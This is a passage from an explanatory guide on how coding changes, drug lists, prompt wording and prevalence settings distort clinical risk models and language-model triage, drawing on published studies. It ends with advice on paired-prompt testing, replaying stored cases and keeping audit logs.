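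Refitting the slope as well would not help, because a stroke patient gets the same score as any other patient with the same remaining inputs. Checking more patients would not reveal the fault either if the hospital looks only at the average. The hospital would have to check calibration separately for stroke patients, and identify them from the original records, since the model's stroke input is now zero for everyone.

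### The changed amiodarone code

The best-documented failure of this kind occurred at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults in alerts (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). The alerts followed fixed rules without weights or probabilities, so a missing code turned an alert completely on or off.

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, can damage the thyroid. One rule suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

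At first the fault did not affect the alerts. Patients already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so the rule still worked for them. New patients had code 7099, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

In February 2013 one of the researchers used this alert as an example while demonstrating the system, and it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The next day, more than three years after the change, the hospital corrected the rule to accept both codes. The researchers used the trend before and after the fault to estimate that the alert should have fired 33,293 times while the fault lasted. It fired 23,519 times, which is 9,774 (29%) fewer. The number of patients affected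 is smaller than that, because one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly. The study did not measure whether any of them came to harm.

The team then plotted the daily firings of all 201 active alerts and found another that had stopped firing. Over 850 days, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed to appear an estimated 176,708 times. Someone had added conditions on gender and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so no child could meet them. The hospital's change log had no record of the edit and an automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

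A drug-matching fault can also cause too many alerts. Another rule suggested aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who were not already taking one. After a server restart, an outside service that classified drugs began reporting that no drug belonged to this class. The rule then counted every heart patient as not taking one and fired 94,343 times in 19 days, instead of the expected 24,751. Users complained almost at once, but the hospital took several weeks to find and fix the cause. The fourth fault came from a software upgrade and produced over 850,000 extra alerts of all kinds, including one that suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Staff reported the problem immediately.

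Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for clinical software at American healthcare organisations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, while only nine had found any through routine testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users.

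The 93% comes from officers who volunteered through a professional mailing list, so it is not an estimate for hospitals in general. Those with a malfunction to report may have been keener to reply. But they could report only the faults they knew about, and users rarely notice when an alert fails to appear. A follow-up study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found the same patterns across organisations and record systems, including problems after updates to code sets.

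### Drug lists and drug knowledge bases

Many alerts use a value set, which is a list of codes that defines a concept such as "drugs that help people stop smoking". A value set can become wrong when somebody adds a product to the drug database, even if nobody edits the list or the alert.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which the software handled the route of a drug wrongly, for example by treating eye drops like tablets. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, but in 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. One organisation's software automatically added the spray to its list of smoking treatments, so the alert suggesting that doctors offer help with quitting no longer appeared for smokers who used the spray.

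Timolol eye drops for glaucoma caused a similar problem at several organisations. Timolol is a beta-blocker, so alerts recommending beta-blockers for heart patients did not appear for those whose only beta-blocker was the eye drops. In other cases the error produced unwanted alerts. One prompted doctors to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine in patients who used it only as eye drops, and others involved antibiotic eye drops, steroid creams and anaesthetics applied to the skin.

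Two other tools selected the wrong people. A recruitment tool for a study of blood pressure drugs picked out patients using minoxidil for hair loss, and a scheduling tool for COVID-19 vaccines counted steroid injections into a joint as long-term steroid treatment.

Restricting every list by route would not solve the problem. In the remaining case, an organisation had turned off duplicate-drug warnings for drugs given by different routes, so the system gave no warning when patients received both an oral and an injected blood thinner, a combination that can be dangerous.

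Annoyed users' comments, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", revealed three of the faults that caused unwanted alerts. One of the researchers found the smoking fault when he checked his hospital's lists after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray. The researchers recommend searching for lists that contain both forms of a drug that act throughout the body and forms that act only locally. They also suggest an automatic notice whenever an existing drug appears in the database with a new route of administration.

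A hospital can also replace its entire knowledge base, the database of drug rules behind its alerts. In May 2019 a large hospital in Seoul switched from one commercial knowledge base to a cheaper one. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared emergency department prescriptions before and after the switch.

| | Orders with an alert, before | Orders with an alert, after |
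|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Ketorolac 30 mg (painkiller) | 62.2% | 8.3% |
| Propacetamol 1 g (painkiller) | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| Ceftriaxone 2 g (antibiotic) | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| Sodium bicarbonate 8.4%, 20 mL | 0.1% | 57.5% |

The overall rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points because large increases for some drugs offset large decreases for others. Under the old rules, a 30 mg dose of ketorolac exceeded the maximum single dose of 15 mg. The new rules had a very low dose limit for sodium bicarbonate, which emergency doctors often exceed for good reason. Doctors overrode 67.4% of alerts after the switch, up from 60.8%.

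The higher override rate suggests that more of the alerts were unhelpful, but Jung and colleagues did not check whether individual alerts were correct. Some of the change may have other causes, since the second period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the hospital adjusted some dose thresholds during the study. They add that the effects of such a switch are hard to predict without testing, because the suppliers do not disclose their rules to the hospital. This gives operators a reason to run past prescriptions through the new rules before switching and to compare the results drug by drug.

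### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

In October 2015 the United States replaced the ninth revision of its diagnosis codes with the tenth. The number of codes grew from 14,567 to 71,486, and only 5% of the old codes had a one-to-one replacement. Because almost the whole system changed in one month, the switch shows how much recorded disease can change even if patients' health stays the same.

Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems Across the Transition*, examined insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering more than 18 million privately insured people under 65 each month. They counted diagnoses using three systems that group individual codes into broader categories. In the government system used to adjust payments between health insurers, the prevalence of 20 of the 127 categories rose or fell by at least 20% when the diagnosis codes changed.

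| Category in the payment grouping | Immediate change in recorded prevalence |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | +131.5% |
| Unstable angina and similar acute heart disease | −31.6% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | +92.4% |
| Diabetes without complications | −19.1% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | −54.5% |

The number of heart attacks counted by the payment grouping more than doubled in a month because the grouping had begun to include non-STEMI, a type of heart attack it had previously left out. A second grouping, from a federal research agency, already included non-STEMI and showed no meaningful change in heart attacks in the same claims. For diabetes, the new revision of the diagnosis codes had single codes for combinations such as diabetes with low blood sugar, which doctors had previously recorded as two separate diagnoses. The payment grouping counted the combined code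 as diabetes with a complication.

The third grouping, the World Health Organization's broad chapters, had no change as large as 20%. The switch would probably have had little effect on a model that uses only "any disease of the circulatory system", but the input to a model that uses "heart attack" would have depended on who wrote the mapping.

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) tested how the switch could affect a model with no mapping. They could not obtain Epic's sepsis model, so they built two of their own, a neural network and a logistic regression, using the types of input that Epic uses and intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied them unchanged to later years. They also trained versions without the roughly nine chronic conditions that depended on ICD codes.

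| Model | AUROC, 2008–2010 | AUROC, 2017–2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with ICD codes | 0.729 | 0.525 | −0.204 |
| Neural network without ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.671 | −0.045 |
| Logistic regression with ICD codes | 0.706 | 0.626 | −0.080 |
| Logistic regression without ICD codes | 0.715 | 0.633 | −0.082 |

The neural network with ICD codes became almost useless, and removing the codes prevented most of the decline. The logistic regression declined by the same amount with and without the codes, so the damage a lost code does depends on how heavily a model relies on it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the code change was a major cause of the models' degradation. That is convincing for the neural network, but something else must explain the logistic regression's decline. They also found that doctors were taking fewer samples for infection early in a patient's stay, which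 delayed the recorded start of sepsis.

Smaller changes continue every year, as the American authorities add and retire ICD-10 codes (*Bridging the Version Gap*, 2026). The same paper reports that about 18,000 of the 26,000 ICD-10 codes in a large Boston database appear fewer than ten times. An error in mapping one of these rare codes would hardly affect a hospital's overall accuracy figures, so someone has to check the mapping table to find it.

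### The same code at different hospitals

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* points out that two hospitals may give different codes to equivalent laboratory tests even when both use LOINC, the standard vocabulary for such tests. Results can also be in different units.

Coding habits also vary within a hospital. According to *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), coders may record only the immediate complaint for an emergency patient but add chronic diseases for someone on a ward. A missing diabetes code is therefore much weaker evidence against diabetes for the emergency patient than for the ward patient, but the model receives the same zero for both.

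The use of dementia codes can vary widely. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), a Massachusetts General Hospital study, examined US hospital claims from 2016 to 2018 in more than 3,000 counties. It found that codes for unspecified dementia appeared in over 75% of hospital stays with a dementia diagnosis. Some patients first received a specific code, such as Alzheimer's disease, but only an unspecified code on later stays. Coding differed most from the national pattern in counties with more rural patients, more patients on insurance for people with low incomes, or more Black or Hispanic patients with dementia.

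The MGH researchers propose scoring the quality of each patient's coding and multiplying the predicted probability by

1 + α × (patient's score − average score) / average score

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. For dementia they found that 2.5 worked best. At that strength, a patient whose coding score is 20% below average has the predicted risk cut in half. The method improved results for all six conditions in their tests, but they tested it only on artificial records. Poor coding makes a prediction less certain, which is a different thing from making the disease less likely. In practice the adjustment could lower the displayed risk for people who have had the least specialist care, so it needs testing on real patients first.

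One hospital may also record steps that another does not. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, trained models at a children's hospital in Toronto, where the records show when staff ordered a laboratory test, collected the sample and finalised the result. They also tested the models on adult records from Boston, which had no equivalent information. A model that relied on this information would lose it in Boston, however good the mapping.

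*PORTER* (2026) measures the effect of changing only the vocabulary, using the same patients. The researchers rewrote the Toronto hospital's records with a different set of event descriptions, and the model's average AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.848 without retraining. A model trained on the new vocabulary reached 0.873. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur because the original model wasn't trained on the new vocabulary, and the rest because the new vocabulary lacks some information.

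### When a coding change looks like a change in disease

Changing the prevalence setting to match a condition's new recorded rate can be a mistake, as it would have been for heart attacks in October 2015. Entering the new rate from the payment grouping would have multiplied every patient's odds by 2.3, raising a predicted risk of 20% to 37%. If doctors still wanted to predict the original kind of heart attack, no correction was needed. If they wanted to include non-STEMI, the predicted risk should have risen mainly for patients who resembled those with non-STEMI, but a prevalence correction raises everyone's log-odds by the same amount.

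A lost input can mislead the operator in opposite directions. In the stroke example, the average displayed risk falls from 15% to 11%. An operator who watches only the tool's outputs could conclude that the condition has become rarer and lower the assumed prevalence to 11%. The tool would then display 8.5% for the stroke patient whose true risk is 30%. An operator who watches outcomes would find that the tool underestimates risk and would raise every probability. When the two checks imply opposite changes to the same setting, a missing input is a likely explanation.

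| What happened | Average predicted risk | Recorded rate of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The condition became more common | Rises, but usually by less than the outcome | Rises |
| The code for a risk factor stopped matching | Falls | Same |
| The outcome definition became broader | Same | Rises |
| Staff began to recognise more cases | Same | Rises |

The table applies to cases where only one thing changed. If the same code is both a predictor and part of the outcome, one coding change can raise both figures and look just like a real increase in disease.

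Other evidence can help separate these causes. Disease rarely changes overnight, so a jump on the date of a software or coding update suggests a change in recording. The evidence is stronger if a neighbouring category falls at the same time, as angina did when heart attacks rose, or if the broader category stays level. A measurement that doesn't depend on coders, such as a blood test, provides another check.

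Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied models at two German hospitals that predicted sepsis and delirium, both identified from discharge codes, and sudden kidney injury, identified from laboratory-based criteria. AUROCs stayed stable from year to year for all three. Calibration shifted over time for sepsis and delirium at one hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the other, but not for kidney injury at either. When the researchers artificially reduced the number and share of kidney cases to match the rarer conditions, calibration still did not shift. They suspect changes in coding practice explain the difference, but did not test this directly.

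Recorded delirium had also risen at one of the hospitals while staff were working hard to recognise it. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues left the earlier years out of the model's training because so many cases were probably unrecorded. Entering the higher rate into a model already trained on such years might improve its probabilities if staff had overlooked all kinds of patients equally. If they had mostly overlooked quiet, drowsy patients, a constant correction would still leave those patients' predicted risks too low.

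When the cause is an unmatched code, the operator should repair the mapping and remove any constant added to compensate for it. If the hospital in the stroke example repaired the mapping but kept the constant of 0.32, the tool would display 37% instead of 30% for stroke patients, and 15% instead of 11% for everyone else.

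## Changing wording in systems that use language models

A mapping table can make two names for a disease equivalent by giving the model the same code for both. A language model, such as GPT-4, works on the words themselves. It splits its input into short pieces of text, converts each piece to numbers, and builds its answer one piece at a time by using all of these numbers to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" enter this calculation as different numbers. Training usually makes the results similar but doesn't guarantee that they will be the same.

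Wording is an input to a language model, just as blood pressure is an input to a regression model. When an operator edits the wording, the model's weights stay the same, but the ranking of patients, the probabilities and the error profile can all change at once.

### Where the words come from

A hospital system usually joins several texts together before it runs the model, and different people control them.

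| Text | Example of an edit | Whose results can change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Answer briefly" replaces "reason step by step" | Every patient's |
| Permitted answers | "Urgent" and "routine" become three levels | Every patient's |
| Glossary or retrieved guideline | Someone adds a local abbreviation | Those of every patient whose input includes that text |
| Patients' and clinicians' own words | "Water tablet" instead of "diuretic" | That patient's |

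A new row in a mapping table affects only patients who have that code, but a new glossary entry can have wider effects. If the system puts the whole glossary before every case, the new entry slightly changes the input even for patients whose notes never use the abbreviation.

Changing the permitted answers can change the results as well as their labels. If a system divides 100% among the answers on its list, any share given to a new answer such as "unclear" comes from the others. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of medical exam questions in which accuracy fell substantially when "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option.

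Retrieving guidelines doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording either. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models given identical clinical evidence gave contradictory answers depending on whether the question was framed positively or negatively. A hospital that updates a guideline wants some recommendations to change, so it has to distinguish those changes from ones the new guideline doesn't justify.

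### Brand names and paraphrases

In an early test, *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed only the drug names in 726 multiple-choice medical questions, replacing generic names with brand names. Two physicians checked that the questions still made sense. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and by 1% to 10% depending on the model. Llama-3-70B, one of the better open models at the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%.

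Larger models could match brand names to generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, so an inability to match the names doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorised the questions, because many of the questions appear in public training data. But accuracy fell more on the question set that had a 34% overlap with that data than on the one with a 99% overlap, which is the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation alone.

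Drug names may also provide clues. Many generic names have an ending that identifies the type of drug, such as "-olol" for beta-blockers, but brand names often lack one. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the model Olmo 3 appeared to rely on such word parts for 12% to 18% of the drugs tested. For another 51% to 59%, its answers showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge.

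Alkaeed and colleagues tested more kinds of rewording on 16 small open models. They had a language model rewrite each of 200 medical questions in ten ways. Software then kept only rewrites that implied the original and were implied by it. This check matters because ordinary similarity measures can rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as nearly the same. After further checks by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewrites remained.

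Between 7% and 17% of these rewrites changed the answer, depending on the model and question set. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Random variation can't explain these changes, because the researchers always took the model's most probable option. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language were among the most disruptive edits, while expanding abbreviations usually had less effect. Models with extra medical training did not consistently give steadier answers.

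A model can be consistent and still inaccurate. The model with the 15% figure answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, so much of its consistency came from giving wrong answers both before and after the wording changed.

### Patients who write differently

Exam questions are tidier than real messages from patients. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and three other models on just over 200 patient messages and nine rewritten versions of each. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, then extracted three recommendations from every reply, including its own: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

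The researchers also ran the original messages repeatedly and subtracted the changes that occurred without any rewording. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points averaged over the four models.

| Rewrite | Advice changed | Care wrongly reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, emotional language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain, anxious language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
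| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra blank spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capital letters | 5.4 | 2.9 |

When extra spaces were inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Most rewrites changed advice to see a clinician more often for women. Advice about managing at home was often less consistent for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a hospital that checked only the average would have missed these problems. But in simulated conversations based on about 1,300 other cases, accuracy fell by around 7 percentage points.

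An emotional rewrite might also change the medical meaning, and so make a different recommendation correct. Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) addressed this by comparing five models with ten physicians, who assessed 2,454 of the study's 6,232 scenarios. Before any rewording, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority judgment 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Colourful language reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points.

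The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across two gender rewrites and two tone rewrites.

| | Overall | Test or referral | See a clinician | Manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
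| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

The physicians were steady partly because of how the researchers selected these cases. The models' losses are harder to dismiss, although an unchanged yes-or-no judgment doesn't prove that two messages are medically identical. MedGemma was the steadiest model but had the lowest accuracy before rewording.

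The two studies found errors in different directions. In the 2025 study, the rewrites tended to reduce care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often increased it. An operator therefore can't assume that rewording will err on the side of caution, or correct for its effect with a fixed adjustment.

### Stronger models and other languages

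Some newer models give much steadier answers when instructions are reworded. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, using four sets of instructions with the same meaning. In a test that included several patient histories, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947 for agreement between answers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers of weaker open models changed substantially.

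Translation also affects some models more than others. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared six models on the same clinical cases in English and Polish. GPT-5 performed about equally well in both languages, while some other models did materially better in English. Bielik, a model built for Polish, had no advantage in Polish.

Given these results, it is unreasonable to assume that every system has the error rates of small or older models. A hospital that replaces a large commercial model with a small one it can run on its own computers also has reason to test again, even if the instructions stay the same.

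### Writing a prevalence into the instructions

An operator can also write the local prevalence into the instructions, for example "5% of our patients have this condition". The system processes this sentence as ordinary input text, so it doesn't necessarily apply the prevalence correction as it would if the operator had filled in a prevalence field.

Suppose the instructions include a prevalence of 20% and the model outputs a probability of 30% for a patient. If the operator changes the 20% to 5%, the correct new probability is 8.3%, as in the earlier example. The model might output 8.3%, but it might also stay at 30% or copy the 5%. It might lower the probability correctly for this patient and too much for the next, which could change the ranking of patients, whereas the formula always preserves the ranking.

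Language models appear to respond to information about base rates. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave 322 cases from a radiology quiz to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked for its three most likely diagnoses. With no context, the list contained the right diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the researchers told the model that it was a quiz in which rare diseases were more likely, and fell to 59.9% when they described a primary care clinic instead.

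Both changes were in the direction expected from Bayes' rule. But the instructions contained no numerical prevalence, and the researchers measured correct diagnoses rather than probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the model adjusted by the right amount. The clinic version also told the model that it was an experienced primary care physician, which may account for part of the drop. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) examines how assigned medical roles shape clinical decisions. The researchers ran each version only once.

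GPT-4 did well when the task was pure arithmetic. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 100 times for the probability of disease in each of five cases and compared its answers with those of 553 clinicians. On a basic statistics question where the correct probability after a positive test was 2%, GPT-4's median answer was 2% and the clinicians' was 95%.

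GPT-4 did much worse on some of the realistic cases. One described a patient with harmless bacteria in the urine as having a urinary tract infection. After a positive test, GPT-4's median estimate of the chance of infection was 90%, while the reference range was 0% to 8%. For a heart case it gave 69%, against a range of 2% to 11%. Clinicians were also badly wrong on both. GPT-4 could combine the numbers in a simple problem, but it did not always give sensible probabilities when it had to judge the evidence in a patient's story.

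Results from other studies are also mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and evidence that models neglect them less when the problem uses counts, such as "50 of every 1,000 patients", instead of percentages. *BASIL* (2025) cites a study in which models' updates departed further from Bayes' rule than people's did, and another in which models stated well-calibrated probabilities.

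An operator can check the effect of a stated prevalence without patient outcomes by running the same cases with different prevalences in the instructions and comparing the answers with the formula. The formula moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so if the log-odds in the model's answers move by very different amounts, the model is not applying the correction. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a related design. It asks a model separately for the base rate, the strength of the evidence and the final probability to check whether the three answers fit together. Passing such a test shows only that the answers are consistent, and both probabilities for a patient could still be wrong.

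The alternative is to leave prevalence out of the instructions and apply the formula to the probabilities afterwards, as Iqbal and colleagues did with typed decision models. *AI4Fire* (2026) did the same for forecasts of wildfire danger. The instructions did not include the prevalence (33.9% of 386 test cases), and every model's stated probabilities were worse calibrated than a simple forecast based on the month. After a prevalence correction, both open models still had measurably higher squared error than that forecast, but no commercial model did.

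The wildfire test favoured the correction by using the exact rate in the test sample. But the stable-groups assumption was partly false, because the dataset's creators had chosen the negative cases by their inputs, such as distance from fires.

A correction applied afterwards still requires calibrated probabilities and the right built-in prevalence. Some systems use the model's internal probability for a word such as "yes" instead of asking the model for a figure, but *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* states in its subtitle that next-word probability "is not pre-test probability". Editing the instructions can also change the built-in prevalence, so the operator has to estimate it again with the new wording.

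Using both methods can adjust for prevalence twice. If the sentence in the instructions has already lowered a patient's probability from 30% to 8.3%, and the software then applies the correction from 20% to 5% prevalence, the displayed risk becomes 1.9%.

### Testing a change of wording

A paired-prompt test runs the same cases with the old and the new wording and compares the recommendations. For example, *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* describes a test on 103 chest X-rays with three versions of the instructions: the original, one that added step-by-step reasoning, and one cut to a short paragraph.

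If the new text is meant to have the same meaning, someone who knows the subject should first confirm that it does. If a hospital wants to change both a policy and its phrasing, it should test each change separately, or it won't know which one caused a difference in the results.

Language models can also give different answers to identical text, because they usually choose each piece of the answer partly at random. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes repeatability (agreement under identical conditions) from reproducibility (agreement under conditions that differ in ways specified beforehand). A paired test needs to measure both.

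Identical runs of a language model can give different results. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three identical runs had similar average scores, but any two agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 individual classifications. A hospital that ran each wording once could mistake this 3% to 5% variation for an effect of its edit. Turning the model's randomness setting to zero reduces the variation, but some commercial models don't offer that setting.

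The operator should therefore run each case at least twice with each wording. Suppose the model recommends urgent care for a patient with probability p under the old wording and q under the new one. Two runs with the old wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with the new wording disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

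effect of wording = (p − q)²

The effect of a new wording is zero only if each patient is equally likely to get the recommendation under both wordings. For example, suppose a hospital tests 1,000 stored cases. Two runs with the same wording disagree in 4% of cases, whichever wording it is, while runs with different wordings disagree in 7%. The effect of the new wording is the difference, 3 percentage points, which is equivalent to completely reversing the recommendation for 3% of patients.

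Smaller shifts need more runs to detect. If a change in wording lowers a patient's chance of an urgent recommendation from 90% to 60%, the formula gives only 0.09, and a majority vote over many runs would usually be "urgent" under both wordings. But if the system runs the case only once, the patient's chance of missing the recommendation rises from 10% to 40%. Five or ten runs per wording would make such a shift easier to detect. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, used five separate sessions for each of four hospital decisions, such as whether to give a transfusion at a borderline blood count.

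Tests should use separate sessions because earlier answers can influence later ones. *Same Facts, Different Updates* compared models given only the second version of a medical case with models that could also refer to their previous answer, and concluded that this choice affects the results. The model version and randomness setting should also stay fixed during the test. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends standardising and documenting the structure of the instructions and the generation settings as part of the validated workflow.

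The hospital should decide how much change it will accept before running the test, because once it has seen the results it could always choose a limit that its preferred wording meets. It might set a limit of 2% for all changed recommendations and a much lower one for changes from urgent care to staying at home. The estimate plus its margin of error should be below the limit, so an estimate of 1.5% with a margin of 1 point either way would not meet a limit of 2%.

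If a test of 1,000 cases finds no harmful changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a subgroup with 100 cases, it could be as high as about 3%. A hospital that wants the same assurance for patients who write in a second language would need to include as many of their messages as it needs for the whole test, or accept more uncertainty about the results for them.

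## Using audit trails to detect errors and drift

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of settings, changes, inputs and outputs from which staff can reconstruct what the system did. A hospital needs this record to compare an old wording with a new one on stored cases, and to answer a doctor who asks months later why the tool did not alert for a particular patient. The record also helps staff notice drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, the prevalence, or the relation between inputs and outcome. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

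### Settings, outputs and outcomes

A full audit needs three records, which hospitals often keep in different systems.

| Record | Example of what it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Settings: who changed what, when and why | The assumed prevalence went from 20% to 5% on 3 March | Whether patients' risks changed as intended |
| Outputs: what the system received and produced | Stroke patients' scores fell on 3 March | Whether the lower scores are right |
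| Outcomes: what then happened to each patient | 7.5% of patients had the condition, not 5% | Why the rate differs |

The settings record should keep the old and new values, the reason for the change, and the source of any number entered. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a registry that also stores "roll-back handles" so staff can restore an earlier version. For systems that use language models, *A prebill control plane for record integrity* recommends tracking versions of prompts, templates, thresholds and models, because all of them affect the system's behavior.

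### What to store with each output

Suppose the only number in a patient's record is a displayed risk of 8.3%. The model might have produced 30%, which the prevalence correction from 20% to 5% then lowered to 8.3%, or it might have produced 8.3% with no correction. A reviewer needs the raw score and the settings in force at the time to tell which happened.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
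| Model version | Which weights produced the score? |
| Built-in and local prevalence | What correction did the software apply? |
| Cutoff | Should this probability have triggered an alert? |
| Mapping version, and inputs before and after mapping | Did the patient have no stroke, or did the stroke code fail to match? |
| Time of each measurement | How old was the blood test? |
| Raw and adjusted score, unrounded | Did the model or the correction cause the change? |
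| Alert calculated and alert shown | Did another rule suppress the alert? |
| Staff response | Did anyone see the alert and act on it? |
| Outcome, with its date and definition | Was the prediction right, and by which standard? |

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a common format for recording every model run. Its nine fields are a header, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts, the outputs, the outcomes and user feedback. The system writes the first part of the record when the model starts and adds the rest later, so a failed run is still recorded and outcomes can be added months afterwards. No field is specifically for local settings, so an operator would have to decide where to record the prevalence, cutoff and mapping version.

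At a hospital in Bern, researchers used MedLog to record 223,840 runs of a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. The records included the age of each laboratory result, which revealed a fault that doctors could not see at the bedside. Even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 18% when the last lactate test was under two hours old to 1% when it was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign of risk, because doctors test patients they are worried about. If the log had stored only the lactate value, the falling risk would have looked like an improvement in the patient.

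In the Bern records, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when a doctor is usually at the bedside anyway. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. After a change like that, a log that stores only the alerts shown would make the model look less likely to give a warning than before.

### Replaying stored cases

A replay test runs stored cases through the old and new settings and compares the outputs. It doesn't require patient outcomes, so a hospital can run it before a change goes live. For some changes, the hospital knows exactly how the outputs should differ. For example, changing the assumed prevalence from 20% to 5% must lower every patient's log-odds by 1.56, while renaming a display label must leave them unchanged.

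| Change in log-odds between old and new settings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| −1.56 for everyone | The correction works |
| 0 for everyone | The system ignored the new setting |
| −3.12 for everyone | The software applied the correction twice |
| −2.94 for everyone | Someone also changed the built-in prevalence from 20% to 50% |
| −1.67 for a patient at 30%, −3.43 for a patient at 90% | The software multiplied each probability by a quarter |
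| −2.76 for stroke patients, −1.56 for everyone else | The stroke code, worth 1.2, stopped matching in the same update |

The comparison should use unrounded scores. If a patient's risk falls from 5% to 1.1% but the system stores the new risk as 1%, the log-odds appear to change by −1.65 instead of −1.55, and staff could waste time looking for a fault.

Replaying cases also predicts the new alert rate. In the earlier example, 10,000 patients from the hospital with 5% prevalence trigger about 1,600 alerts under the old prevalence setting, and about 280 under the new one if the cutoff stays at 0.30. The hospital can use these numbers to decide whether to keep the cutoff before making the change. Afterwards, it can compare the actual alert rate with the predicted 2.8%.

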